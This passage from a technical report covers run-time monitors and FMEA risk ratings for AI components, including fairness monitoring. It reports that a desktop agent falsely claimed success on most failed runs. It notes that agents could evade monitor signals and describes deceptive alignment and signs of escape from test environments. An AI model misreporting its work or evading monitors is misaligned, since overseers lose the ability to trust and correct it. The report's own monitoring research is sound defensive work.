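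Checking alarms by hand removes false ones but doesn't find missed failures. NIST, the US standards agency, had people check every case of successful cheating that its transcript-review tool reported, and warns that the tool may have missed others. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated how much its monitor misses by testing it on cheating that people had found by hand. Those cases may be easier to detect than the ones nobody has noticed. The institute treats its measured cheating rates as lower bounds.

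### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

A monitor that rejected every prediction would let no errors through, but it would also make the component useless. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, therefore introduced three metrics that measure benefit and cost together. For a component that processes separate images, they are simple shares of all images:

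- Safety gain is the share on which the model is wrong and the monitor rejects the prediction.
- Residual hazard is the share on which the model is wrong and the monitor accepts the prediction.
- Availability cost is the share on which the model is right but the monitor rejects the prediction.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's error rate without a monitor. For example, if a model makes 10 wrong predictions on 100 images and a monitor rejects 6 of them along with 9 correct predictions, the safety gain is 6%, the residual hazard 4% and the availability cost 9%.

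A wrong prediction doesn't always endanger the larger system. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) therefore recommends judging a monitor within the system it protects. In a simulator, engineers can run the same scenarios with and without the monitor, then count the critical situations it prevented and its unnecessary interventions. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the three metrics to a driving monitor and likewise treats unnecessary interventions as lost availability.

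### Three monitors for runway detection

Dario and colleagues used these metrics to compare three monitors for their runway detector. The detector is a small YOLOv5 network, and other software would use the box it draws around the runway to calculate the aircraft's position. The team trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, made with Google Earth Studio, and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway or drew a false box. A box also counted as false if its intersection over union with the true box was below 0.7, a stricter limit than the common 0.5.

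The monitors work in series. Before the detector runs, an ODD monitor checks whether the aircraft is within a cone-shaped approach path. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away and at most 4 degrees to either side, with further limits on its descent angle and orientation. A real aircraft would get these values from satellite navigation and motion sensors. The ODD also requires clear daylight, but the monitor couldn't check this because the data set doesn't record weather or lighting. Next, an image monitor checks brightness, saturation, entropy and edges, and rejects images with extreme values. After the detector has run, a box monitor checks the detector's internal values.

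The last column of the table, added for comparison, shows how many percentage points of error would disappear, on average, if software rejected the same number of images at random.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 0 |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 4.1 |
| Image | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 3.9 |
| Box | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 2.1 |
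| ODD and image | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 7.0 |
| ODD and box | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 5.6 |
| Image and box | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 5.5 |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 8.2 |

Together, the monitors removed almost half of the errors, leaving an undetected error in 10.5% of images. They mostly caught different errors, so their safety gains nearly add up. But they also wrongly rejected 31.1% of all images, or about 39% of those the detector got right. In total, they rejected 40.8% of images and removed 9.7 percentage points of error. Rejecting as many images at random would have removed 8.2 points, which is not much less. The box monitor alone removed nearly twice as much error as rejecting the same number of images at random would have.

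The detector was wrong on 17.7% of the images that all three monitors accepted, only slightly less than the 20.2% for all images. Without the image monitor, the ODD and box monitors achieved almost the same error rate, 17.6%, while rejecting 27.7% of the images instead of 40.8%. On normal images, the image monitor therefore reduced availability without making the accepted predictions more reliable.

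The ODD monitor needs a different standard because it rejects some correct predictions by design. If the aircraft is 5 degrees to one side, the monitor rejects the image even if the detector finds the runway, because the detector is not approved for that position. How much the monitor reduces availability also depends on how many test images lie outside the cone, here about a fifth. An aircraft that keeps to the normal approach path would trigger it less often.

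In a second experiment, the team corrupted the test images in five ways at three levels of severity. The ODD monitor could not detect the corruption because the recorded positions stayed the same. The table shows the results for the middle level of severity, with every figure given as a share of all images.

| Corruption | Errors without a monitor | Image monitor: errors left | Image monitor: correct images rejected | Box monitor: errors left | Box monitor: correct images rejected |
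|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 26.1% | 6.2% | 58.7% | 20.4% | 8.6% |
| Frosted blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| Defocus blur | 42.1% | 0% | 57.9% | 32.7% | 11.6% |
| Brightness | 45.1% | 0.5% | 53.7% | 32.3% | 9.0% |
| Noise | 60.0% | 0% | 40.0% | 56.3% | 14.6% |

The image monitor rejected every image with defocus blur or noise, so it blocked all the detector's correct predictions along with its errors. Dario and colleagues consider such high rejection rates acceptable because these corruptions are relatively rare. Fog is also outside the detector's operational design domain. The monitor rejected about as many images with frosted blur as normal images, even though the detector's error rate had nearly doubled. At the highest severity, it rejected 72% of the images with frosted blur.

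Dario and colleagues conclude that availability with these monitors is still too low for safety-critical systems. They tested each image separately and used only synthetic images. In a real landing, the system might tolerate one rejected image if it accepts the next.

### When an alarm is worth acting on

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated how many false alarms are acceptable if each alarm makes a robot stop and restart its task. In their simulations, a vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. A failing attempt wastes time until it reaches the limit of 220 steps. They assigned a penalty of 1 to a reset and 0.1 to a typical successful attempt.

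In one set of 481 tasks, 13.7% of attempts failed. A monitor that raised an alarm when the robot's arm had hardly moved for some time caught 88% of these failures, at step 133 on average. Stopping there saves 87 steps, a gain of about 0.09 units. A false alarm causes a loss of about 1.24 units, because the robot needs a reset and another attempt, which may fail. One false alarm therefore cancels the gain from about 14 caught failures.

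In 1,000 attempts, the monitor catches about 121 failures. Stopping them early saves enough to offset nearly nine false alarms among the 863 successful attempts, a false-alarm rate of 1.01%. The measured rate was 7.25%, so using the monitor was more wasteful than letting every failed attempt run to the end. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would save only enough to offset a false-alarm rate of about 3%.

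These limits apply to failures that waste only time. If a failed attempt could also damage a product or injure someone, catching it would prevent more harm and justify more false alarms. Monitoring can also be worthwhile when failures are common. One of the monitors did save time with a weakened model that failed in 34% of attempts.

The same alarm can be worth more with a different response. When an alarm triggered a short recovery movement instead of a reset, the extra cost fell by a factor of 3 to 13, although none of the monitors clearly saved money in the main tests. Timing also matters. The team restarted 66 failed attempts from many points, and in only 14 attempts they found a point from which simply continuing would probably have succeeded at least half the time. Allowing the recovery movement as well raised this number to 34. An alarm could still save time in the other 32 attempts,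 but it could not rescue them.

### Choosing a response

Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, an assessment catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, require a planned response for every kind of problem that a monitor is meant to detect. The response determines what the monitor has to achieve, so the catalogue asks developers to specify at least four things for each detection method:

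- Reliability: a metric for the method's performance and a limit on how often it may fail to detect the problem.
- Response time: the longest acceptable delay, which depends on the response. A monitor that triggers a brake has to be faster than one that schedules a repair.
- Threshold: a justified limit where the component's performance declines gradually.
- Generalizability: how well the method must work on inputs that its designers did not anticipate, if they can't measure how much of the relevant range their tests cover.

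A fallback keeps at least the basic function going. For instance, an automated car can briefly ignore a very uncertain detection if the last known distance to the object is large enough for the car's speed. Otherwise, the car should brake. A fallback needs a time limit after which the system stops, because the danger grows the longer the information is missing.

Stopping puts the system into a safe state in which it no longer does its job. The camera station can stop safely by halting the conveyor. A landing aircraft can't stop in the air, so it needs another way to navigate or a pilot who can abort the landing. If stopping could cause damage, the catalogue requires developers to compare several strategies and choose the one that causes the least damage.

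A system can also pass control to a person. The catalogue requires developers to tell users beforehand that this may happen and what to do. Human review works best when the decision can wait, as when the camera station diverts a doubtful part to an inspector. The system must then raise no more alarms than the inspectors have time to check, or they will face an alarm flood like those in industrial control rooms.

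Kumar and colleagues compared stopping an agent at an alarm with getting help. Without a monitor, their agent completed 290 of 361 tasks (80.3%). Stopping it at each alarm saved 28% of its output tokens but reduced the completion rate to 72.3%, because some flagged runs would have succeeded.

The team then used the alarms to trigger a stronger model, which could correct the agent or make it plan again. With this help, the agent completed 23 of the 70 tasks it had failed, and the stronger model was needed on only 38 of the 70. Having the stronger model plan all 70 from the start also led to 23 completions. The monitor also flagged 46 successful runs, and 8 of these failed when the team repeated them with the stronger model's help. The estimated total is therefore 305 completed tasks, or 84.5%. The team did not test calling the stronger model at random moments, so part of the gain may come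 from its help rather than from the timing of the alarms.

### When the monitor fails

Lin and Zhang (2025), in *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System*, list four ways monitoring can fail. It can stop without notice, miss drift, produce so many false alarms that people ignore it, or leave parts of the system unwatched. Their example is a building whose monitoring logs stop after a software update, which hides later faults. They do not measure how common each failure is.

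A regular signal from the monitor can show that it is running, but not that it still detects anything. Engineers can test detection by feeding the monitor inputs that should trigger an alarm, such as a stored photograph that is too dark. Poretschkin and colleagues require tests that deliberately trigger the detection methods, so that developers can check the response as well as the alarm.

Several monitors can fail for the same reason. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of failures. If their misses are independent, only 1% of failures go undetected. But if 5% of failures come from a dirty lens that neither monitor can detect, at least 5% go undetected. Poretschkin and colleagues therefore require developers who rely on several complementary measures to show that the risk of correlated failure is manageable.

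A monitor can also fail for the same reason as the model it monitors, as the box monitor did when noise corrupted the runway images. At the middle level of noise, it removed only 3.7 points of error, whereas rejecting the same number of images at random would have removed 11.

With a false-alarm limit of 10%, the monitor built by Kumar and colleagues caught 61% of failures on tasks involving several applications, 22% on browser tasks and none on media-player or document tasks. The missed failures were mostly short runs in which the agent did nothing unusual and then wrongly reported success. In one document task, the agent correctly carried out a plan that contained wrong assumptions about formatting, so no metric on its behaviour would have revealed the mistake.

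An agent's own report is not a good substitute for monitoring. Of the agent's 71 failed runs, 64 ended with a claim of success, and in about 9,100 calls it never used its option to report failure. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate deception, but they warn that an agent could easily avoid some of the signals, for example by leaving out phrases that suggest trouble or keeping its runs short. They advise developers never to train an agent against its monitor, because the agent could learn to avoid alarms without failing less often.

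## How detectability is rated in a risk analysis

A factory can't build a monitor for every way its AI components might fail, so engineers have to decide which failures to address first. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), this order depends partly on how hard each failure is to detect.

### The risk priority number

A team multiplies its three ratings for each failure mode, which are severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D):

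risk priority number = S × O × D

Each rating runs from 1 to 10, so the result lies between 1 and 1,000. A detection rating of 10 means the failure is among the hardest to detect.

A team might rate the camera station as follows:

| Failure mode | S | O | D | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a cracked part in dim light | 8 | 4 | 10 | 320 |
| Rejects a sound part | 3 | 6 | 3 | 54 |
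| Gives no label | 4 | 2 | 1 | 8 |

The missed cracks rank first mainly because nobody would notice them. If they were as easy to detect as a missing label, their score would be 32, lower than the score for the false rejects. A brightness alarm that lowered the detection rating from 10 to 5 would halve the score to 160.

The formula has no term for false alarms. A monitor that stopped the line for every part would catch every failure and get a detection rating of 1. To account for false alarms, the team can add "stops the line unnecessarily" to the worksheet as a separate failure mode.

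### Failure families and detection in TAI-PRM

TAI-PRM extends the worksheet from technical faults to requirements such as transparency and human oversight. It was developed because manufacturers' standards for machinery and workers' safety, in place since the 1990s, need revision to cover AI (Vyhmeister, Gonzalez-Castane and Östbergy, 2022, *Risk as a driver for AI framework development on manufacturing*). Its main principle is that companies must handle ethical considerations as hazards (Vyhmeister and González-Castañé, *Trustworthy AI*, the framework's online repository).

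The framework sorts failures into eleven families: bias, privacy, data governance, accountability, transparency, robustness, safety, human oversight, users' values, societal well-being and environmental well-being. Its developers have collected more than 130 failure modes from the literature and from industrial case studies. Each entry has an identifier, a family, a definition, an example and a driver, which is the kind of source the failure comes from. A driver can be physical, such as a lens or a cable, or it can be in the data, the algorithm, the user interface or the values and biases of the people involved.

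When a team identifies a driver, a warning gives the failure mode and its family. The framework calls for metrics that detect failure modes, and for devices such as circuit breakers that act when the metrics detect one. However, the entries include no metric or alarm limit, so each team has to find its own. The framework does list accuracy, error rate, precision and the F1 score as metrics for AI components, but computing them requires correct answers, which are usually missing during operation.

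Sensors appear in TAI-PRM mostly as parts that can fail. They can also help detect failures, but if a warning comes from an outside device over a network, the team should consider the limits of the connection and may have to accept less risk. For example, a light sensor beside the lamp is of little use while its wireless link is down. Metaparameters come up mainly in advice on saving energy, such as storing the results of compute-heavy tuning runs for reuse. A team that wanted an alarm for a changed decision threshold would itself have to add it to the worksheet.

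### A human-detection component

The framework's published example is a component that detects people in a factory and predicts what task they are doing. It comes from ASSISTANT, a European project with five academic and seven industrial partners. Under the EU's AI Act, the team classified the part of the component that controls robots as high-risk and the computer vision part as limited-risk. The worksheet covers only the computer vision part.

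This classification determined which families the team examined: robustness, safety, transparency, and societal and environmental well-being. The team found no failure modes for well-being. It did not examine privacy or bias, although the component observes people.

| Family | Risk priority numbers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 80, 50, 75, 25 | 57.5 |
| Transparency | 100, 200 | 150 |
| Safety | 50 | 50 |
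| Total of the averages | | 257.5 |

To combine failure modes, TAI-PRM weights each failure mode's risk priority number by the share of failures that take that form, then adds up the results. The component was still at an early stage and had no failure records, so the team gave equal weights to the failure modes within each family. It compared the total of 257.5 with the limits for limited-risk components, and the verdict was "tolerate", which means the company leaves the component as it is and reviews the risk periodically. The other possible verdicts are to treat the risk, transfer it to someone else, or terminate the component.

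Averaging can hide a serious failure mode. The transparency problem that scored 200 adds only 100 to the total, and two problems at 150 would have given the same result. The team checked the seven scores separately and found each below its limit for treatment, but a manager who saw only the total would not know that one was at 200.

An average can also fall when a team finds more problems. If the team had found a fifth robustness problem with a score of 10, the component would have looked safer, because the robustness average would have dropped from 57.5 to 48 and the total from 257.5 to 248.

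The weights are also inconsistent. TAI-PRM defines each weight as a share of all failures in the system, so the weights should add up to 1 across the whole worksheet. In the example, they add up to 1 within each family, and so to 3 overall. Equal weights for all seven failure modes would give 580 ÷ 7, or about 83. Under the published method, the total tends to grow with the number of families examined, so a more thorough analysis can make a component look worse.

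The verdict depends heavily on where the limits are. TAI-PRM suggests using quartiles, so that a company tolerates scores in the lowest quarter, treats or transfers those in the middle half, and terminates components with scores in the highest quarter. Of the 1,000 possible combinations of three ratings, 78% give a product below 257.5. If a company took its quartiles from these combinations, 257.5 would be in the highest quarter, and the single score of 200 would call for treatment. If it divided the range from 0 to 1,000 into four equal parts, the limit for toleration would be 250, and 257.5 would just exceed it. The team's limits must have been more lenient. The framework allows this because companies can set their own limits, though they should be stricter with components in higher risk classes. The developers expect to refine the suggested ranges as they gain experience.

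*TAI-PRM*, which presents the framework, reports that academic and industrial organisations helped validate it and improved its risk assessment and metrics. The example shows that a team can complete the worksheet, but it doesn't test whether high-scoring failures turned out to be the most harmful.

### What a better detector changes

One of the robustness problems, which the team called "disruptive traits", has an occurrence of 2, a severity of 5 and a detection rating of 5, so its score is 2 × 5 × 5 = 50. If a better detector improved the detection rating to 2, the score would fall to 20 and the robustness average to 50, which would lower the component's total by 7.5 points to 250. Cutting the score of 200 by the same proportion would lower the total by 60 points, so the worksheet can help a team decide which failure to monitor first.

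To justify the lower rating, the team needs evidence about how many of these failures the detector catches. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022) uses a scale from radiation therapy that ties detection ratings to probabilities. On this scale, a failure gets a 1 if its chance of going undetected is below 1 in 10,000, and a 10 if that chance is above 1 in 5.

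Few of the monitors described so far would improve a rating on this scale. The three runway monitors together caught just under half of the detector's errors, and the monitor for desktop agents caught 42% of failures at its 10% limit. Both would get a 10, the same rating as having no monitor. Even a monitor that caught 75% of failures would get a 10.

### Why multiplying ratings is a problem

Mercolli and colleagues ask whether it makes sense to simply multiply the three ratings. The ratings are ranks, so a severity of 8 is worse than 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. The product of the three ratings may therefore not be proportional to the risk.

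Their own scales illustrate this. An occurrence of 1 means that a failure happens in fewer than 0.01% of cases, and a 10 means that it happens in more than 5%. Consider two equally severe failures at the ends of these scales:

| | Occurrence | Detection | O × D | Undetected failures per million cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common but easy to detect | 10 (5%) | 1 (0.01% missed) | 10 | 5 |
| Rare but hard to detect | 1 (0.01%) | 10 (20% missed) | 10 | 20 |

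The risk priority numbers are equal, but the checks miss the rare failure four times as often. If the checks missed every case of it, its detection rating would still be 10, and 100 failures per million cases would go undetected.

The product can also rank a catastrophe too low. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies FMECA, a version of FMEA that ranks failure modes by how critical they are, to deceptive alignment, in which an AI system tricks its human reviewers during training and later takes harmful actions to reach its own goals. The paper describes the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as low but not zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low, and calls the resulting score extreme. But ratings of 10, 2 and 10 would give a risk priority number of only 200, the same as for the transparency problem in the factory.

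Small disagreements between raters also change the score a lot. If one person rates a failure 5, 8 and 5, the score is 200. A colleague who rates each item one point lower gets 4 × 7 × 4 = 112, and one who rates each item one point higher gets 324. Mercolli and colleagues warn that the ratings are subjective because reliable data are often missing, which makes the score uncertain. They also mention problems with how the possible scores are distributed. For example, only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur, and none lies between 900 and 1,000.

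When failure rates are known, a team can avoid some of these problems by using measured quantities. TAI-PRM includes such a calculation, the criticality number:

criticality = λ × α × β

Here λ is the component's failure rate, α is the share of failures that take a given form, and β is the probability that such a failure has the stated effect. If a component fails once in 1,000 hours, a quarter of its failures are missed detections, and one missed detection in ten leads to an injury, the criticality is 0.001 × 0.25 × 0.1, or one injury in 40,000 hours. The formula has no separate term for detection. A better monitor would have to be represented by a lower β, because fewer of the missed detections would lead to an injury.

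### Detection before release and monitoring in operation

In 2019, the American Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) and VDA published a joint FMEA handbook that replaced the risk priority number with lookup tables. The tables assign a high, medium or low priority to each combination of ratings and give the most weight to severity.

*Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems with embedded AI* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024) lists the three kinds of analysis in the handbook: design FMEA, process FMEA, and a supplemental FMEA for monitoring and system response. The handbook also separates two meanings of detection that a single rating can confuse. In a design FMEA, the detection rating describes how well tests would reveal a problem before the company releases the product, while in a process FMEA it describes how well factory checks would catch a badly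 made product before it ships.

In the supplemental analysis, the team assesses whether the system can detect a fault while the product is in use and react soon enough to prevent or limit the harm. The team rates frequency and monitoring instead of occurrence and detection, again from 1 to 10. A monitoring rating of 10 means the system can't detect the fault at all or can't do so in time. The team also records the milder effect that remains after the system has reacted, such as a stopped conveyor instead of a cracked part at a customer.

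The two ratings can differ greatly for the same failure. If engineers test the camera station before release with a weak lamp and parts of known condition, they will probably discover that the model misses cracks in dim light, so the detection rating might be 2. If the station has no brightness metric, nobody will notice when the lamp dims a year later, so the monitoring rating is 10. A team that used the detection rating to judge the running station would get a score of 8 × 4 × 2 = 64 instead of 8 × 4 × 10 = 320, and might decide that it didn't need a brightness alarm.

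A monitor can also detect a failure too late. Customer returns reveal missed cracks after six weeks, which helps improve the model but doesn't protect the customers who already have the parts. Even an immediate alarm should get a poor monitoring rating if nobody can respond to it in time. TAI-PRM has only one detection rating, so a team that uses it should write down whether the rating refers to tests before release or to monitoring in operation.

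The handbook's list of seven types of function failure can help a team find failures that need a monitor. The types are no function, partial function, degraded function, intermittent function, unintended function, exceeding function and delayed function. Campean and colleagues examined how the list applies to AI components, using a cruise control that adapts to traffic signs as an example. They argue that "degraded" and "exceeding" don't suit an output that is a category, because a misread sign is simply wrong. They also propose an eighth type, early function.

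These types differ in how easy they are to detect. At the camera station, a clock can detect a label that arrives after the part has passed the reject gate, and a counter can detect a missing label. Neither can detect a wrong label that arrives on time.

### An unstable model in a hospital

Mercolli and colleagues applied FMEA to a hospital workflow in which a model marks possible tumours in scans and physicians then decide on treatment. They present their ratings as an illustration, not as values for hospitals to copy.

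| Cause of failure | O | S | D | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Unsuitable input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Non-robust model | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| Physicians misinterpret the data because of faulty model output | 6 | 10 | 2 | 120 |

A model is non-robust if a small change in its input can greatly change its output. To illustrate the problem, Mercolli and colleagues trained a model to outline the liver in scans. It did well on ordinary test images, but an alteration that a person would hardly notice clearly worsened the outline. Because good test results don't establish that a model is robust, they assume that it isn't and give this failure the worst detection rating. The journal version, *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, keeps this rating.

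In the last row, the detection rating for faulty model output is only 2, because physicians review the images before they decide. The team also drew a fault tree, a diagram of how failures combine to cause an accident. In it, a model error leads to the wrong prescription only if the physicians also fail to recognise the error. The team would therefore lower the model's detection rating in a second round of the analysis. With a rating of 2, the model's score would fall from 240 to 48, although the model would be no better.

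This is reasonable only if the physicians catch the errors. At the Silverline factory, operators looked at the product 82% less often once the inspection cell was running, and physicians might likewise check scans less carefully when a model has already marked them. A hospital can measure how many errors physicians catch by including scans with known model errors in their normal workload.

Mercolli and colleagues also advise hospitals not to rely on a single barrier. They recommend testing the model regularly with the hospital's own images, including corrupted and deliberately altered ones, especially after a software update. These tests can show that the model has changed, but not which of the day's scans it got wrong.

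### Torc's FMEA for the development process

Some failures begin long before a component is in use. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, describes a method for analysing the process of developing a model instead of the finished model. The method, from the self-driving vehicle company Torc Robotics and the testing organisation TÜV Rheinland, divides development into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after deployment. It includes a worksheet already filled with failure modes, causes and countermeasures for each step.

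For example, if the team requests driving data too slowly, the season may change before training begins, and the model learns from outdated conditions. The suggested countermeasure is to specify the season, place or time of day in the request. The worksheet lists poor metaparameter settings as a failure of the tuning step, and the countermeasure is a systematic search for better values. It also advises against letting the model keep learning during operation, to avoid untested changes after release.

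Schmitt and colleagues keep the standard columns for severity, occurrence, detection and the risk priority number, which is the product of the three ratings. Their method therefore has the usual problems of multiplying ratings, and each team has to supply its own ratings. In most steps, detection means discovering a problem in the data or the model before release. The worksheet treats monitoring in operation as a countermeasure. Its remedy for a deployed model getting worse unnoticed is to watch for drift and set acceptable ranges for safety indicators.

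This approach can prevent failures that a run-time monitor would miss. For instance, if the training data contain no photographs of cracked rubber parts, a check on the data request could reveal the gap before anyone builds the model. Schmitt and colleagues write that the method still needs a proof of concept to demonstrate its benefits.

### Signals instead of ratings

For each failure mode, Pan and colleagues' AI-FMEA lists typical causes, signals that may reveal the failure, and controls, instead of giving numerical ratings. The table shows some of these signals. Its last column, added for this report, shows what a monitor would need in order to use them.

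| Failure mode | Signals | What a monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Changed internal values; errors on stored test cases; worse results although inputs are stable | Reference data for the first signal, correct answers for the others |
| Overconfidence | Errors made with high confidence | Correct answers |
| Unsupported text | Missing citations; contradictions with sources | The source documents |
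| Unsafe action | Mismatch with the task; access to passwords or keys; attempted destructive commands | A log of actions and a list of what the task permits |
| Tool failure | Sudden rise in errors; longer runs | A log of tool calls |
| Escape from a test environment | Traffic across the boundary; changed permissions; probing of real systems | Network and access logs |

Such a list is easier to turn into monitors than a detection rating of 7, but it can't replace a measurement because it doesn't show how often each signal appears when the failure occurs. Pan and colleagues propose measuring how many severe actions the monitor misses, the burden of false alarms, how long it takes to detect and contain a failure, and the share of unsafe actions that the system stops before they have an outside effect. A single rating doesn't cover false alarms or delays.

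They also estimate risk without ranks, by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity. This works better than a ten-point scale when a few violations are far worse than the rest. Suppose 99 out of 100 violations cost €1 each and the other costs €10,000. The average is about €101, and almost all of it comes from the one expensive violation. On a scale from 1 to 10, that violation could count for at most ten times as much as one of the others.

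Another recent method, described in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026), leaves out the detection rating. It uses FMEA to sort the failures that monitors have already found in AI agents, so that people can review the most serious ones first. Each failure is scored by severity, probability and exposure. A detection rating would add little because a monitor has already caught the failure. However, failures that no monitor catches are never scored, so a company would still need a separate analysis to decide what its monitors should look for.

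## Failures of fairness, privacy, oversight and accountability

Many of the failure families in TAI-PRM, such as bias, privacy and human oversight, usually leave no trace that software can search for, unlike a failed tool call or a dark photograph. These are also called failures of non-AI requirements, because the same requirements apply to a clerk working with paper files.

Suppose a bank uses a model to approve or refuse loans. If the model refuses an applicant, nobody can tell from that decision alone whether the model is biased, because a fair model refuses people too. Detecting bias requires comparing many decisions, and people disagree about which comparison to make, so a bank and its customers can study the same loan figures and still disagree about whether the decisions are fair.

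The harm may also appear later and elsewhere. If the model leaks a customer's income, a fraudster might use it a year later, while the bank's systems keep working normally. In other cases, the organisation fails even though the component works correctly. For example, the bank may require an employee to review every refusal but allow only ten seconds for each. *AI_TAF* (2025), a method for assessing the trustworthiness of AI systems, argues that such weaknesses in people and teams are harder to monitor than threats to data or algorithms.

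Few monitoring studies deal with these requirements. Of the 136 studies in the 2025 review by Naveed and colleagues, 45 aimed to detect a loss of model performance, 8 to ensure fairness and 3 to ensure privacy. Many studies stated several goals. Detecting a loss of performance made up 18.8% of all stated goals, safe and reliable operation 11.3%, fairness 3.3% and privacy 1.3%. The review's list of metrics for responsible AI has no entry for human oversight or accountability.

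### Comparing groups

The simplest fairness metric compares how often the model decides in favour of each group:

demographic parity difference = approval rate of group A − approval rate of group B

If a bank approves loans for 30% of applicants from group A and 25% from group B, the approval rates differ by 5 percentage points. Software can compute this difference without knowing who would have repaid.

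Dividing the two rates instead of subtracting them gives 0.83. A common American rule of thumb for hiring treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning, so this gap would not trigger one. With approval rates of 3% and 2%, the difference is only one percentage point but the ratio is 0.67, so the choice of calculation can decide whether an alarm is raised.

A different metric, equal opportunity, compares approval rates only among applicants who would repay. The two metrics can conflict. Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply, and 600 in group A and 400 in group B would repay. The table compares two policies for a bank that can predict repayment perfectly.

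| Policy | Approved from A | Approved from B | Demographic parity difference | Equal opportunity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone who would repay | 600 | 400 | 20 points | 0 |
| Approve the best 500 from each group | 500 | 500 | 0 | −17 points |

Under the second policy, the bank approves 500 of the 600 people in group A who would repay (83%). In group B, it approves all 400 who would repay and 100 who would default. Someone could defend the first policy because it treats equally reliable borrowers alike, while a critic could object that past discrimination may explain why fewer people in group B can repay. A monitor can compute either metric, but the results don't determine which policy is fairer.

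The problem of selective labels in lending, described earlier, also makes equal opportunity harder to monitor.

### How many decisions a comparison needs

A small gap can arise by chance, so the bank needs enough decisions to tell a real difference from luck. For two groups of equal size, the number needed from each is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the approval rates. The value 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap. For rates of 30% and 25%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.3975 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,250 decisions per group.

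| Approval rates | Decisions needed per group | Time at 20 per group a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 20% | 290 | Two weeks |
| 30% and 25% | 1,250 | Two months |
| 30% and 28% | 8,070 | 13 months |

During the two months in the middle row, the bank would refuse about 60 people from group B who would have received a loan at group A's approval rate.

Gaps take longer to detect in smaller groups. If only 2 of the bank's 40 daily applicants belong to group B, the bank needs about 620 decisions from that group, or ten months of data, to detect the 5-point gap. Checking a subgroup, such as older women in group B, takes even longer.

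Checking early doesn't solve the problem, because after 100 decisions per group, the 95% confidence interval around a 5-point gap extends about 12 points on either side. The data are therefore consistent with both a large bias against group B and a moderate bias against group A.

### Fairness monitors

Much fairness software evaluates a model at only one point in time. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes that two open-source toolkits, AIF360 and Fairlearn, do this. It also describes a 28-test checklist for releasing machine learning systems. The checklist includes a pre-release test for inclusion, but none of its seven monitoring tests covers fairness.

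Amazon SageMaker Clarify, a commercial service, recalculates bias metrics for each scheduled period and raises an alarm if the confidence interval for that period falls outside an allowed range. At 20 decisions a day per group, one week provides 140 decisions per group. The interval around a 5-point gap then extends about 10 points on either side, so a weekly check could miss the gap every week for a year.

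*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* instead uses a CUSUM chart to add up small excesses over several periods. In the example, a 5-point gap is about 0.9 standard deviations of the weekly figure, so with the usual settings the chart would signal after about 11 weeks on average. This is no faster than one test after two months, but the bank doesn't have to guess when the gap will begin.

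Other monitors update after every decision. The method in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) estimates fairness from the sequence of decisions made by a system already in use, with statistical error bounds. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) adapts a general monitoring language so that engineers can concisely write rules about conditional probabilities, such as the probability of approval given membership of group B.

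Running a monitor like this doesn't require knowledge of how the model works, so *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023) suggests that a trusted outside body could run one as a watchdog. It also warns that decisions that look fair individually can have biased effects over time. For example, a refused loan may prevent someone from building a credit history, which makes the next refusal more likely. Comparing approval rates each month would not reveal the cause of this cycle.

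### When the group is unknown

All these monitors require data on which group each applicant belongs to, and a bank often has no record of this. It could infer the group from names or addresses, but *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) notes that such methods often introduce bias and raise legal concerns.

Errors in the inferred groups also make real gaps harder to detect. Suppose the two groups are equally large and software puts 20% of each into the other. The measured approval rates become 29% and 26%, so the gap shrinks from 5 points to 3. The bank would need about 3,470 decisions per group to detect it, nearly three times as many as with correct groups.

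*Beyond Internal Data* instead works out every combination of groups and decisions that is consistent with separate data sets. For example, suppose a bank approves 900 of 1,000 applicants in a district, and public statistics suggest that 200 of the applicants belong to group B. The bank refused only 100 people, so it must have approved at least 100 of the 200, a rate of 50% to 100%. If it had approved only 300 of the 1,000, the rate for group B could be anything from 0% to 100%. Data on age or occupation might narrow the range.

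Applicants can also reveal their group without any one organisation learning it. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026) describes multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a fairness metric together without showing each other the raw data. A simplified version works as follows:

1. An applicant's phone represents group B as 1 and any other group as 0.
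2. It splits this number into two random parts, such as 738 and −737, and sends one to the bank and the other to an auditor.
3. The bank and the auditor each add up their parts for all approved applicants.
4. The sum of the two totals is the number of approved applicants from group B.
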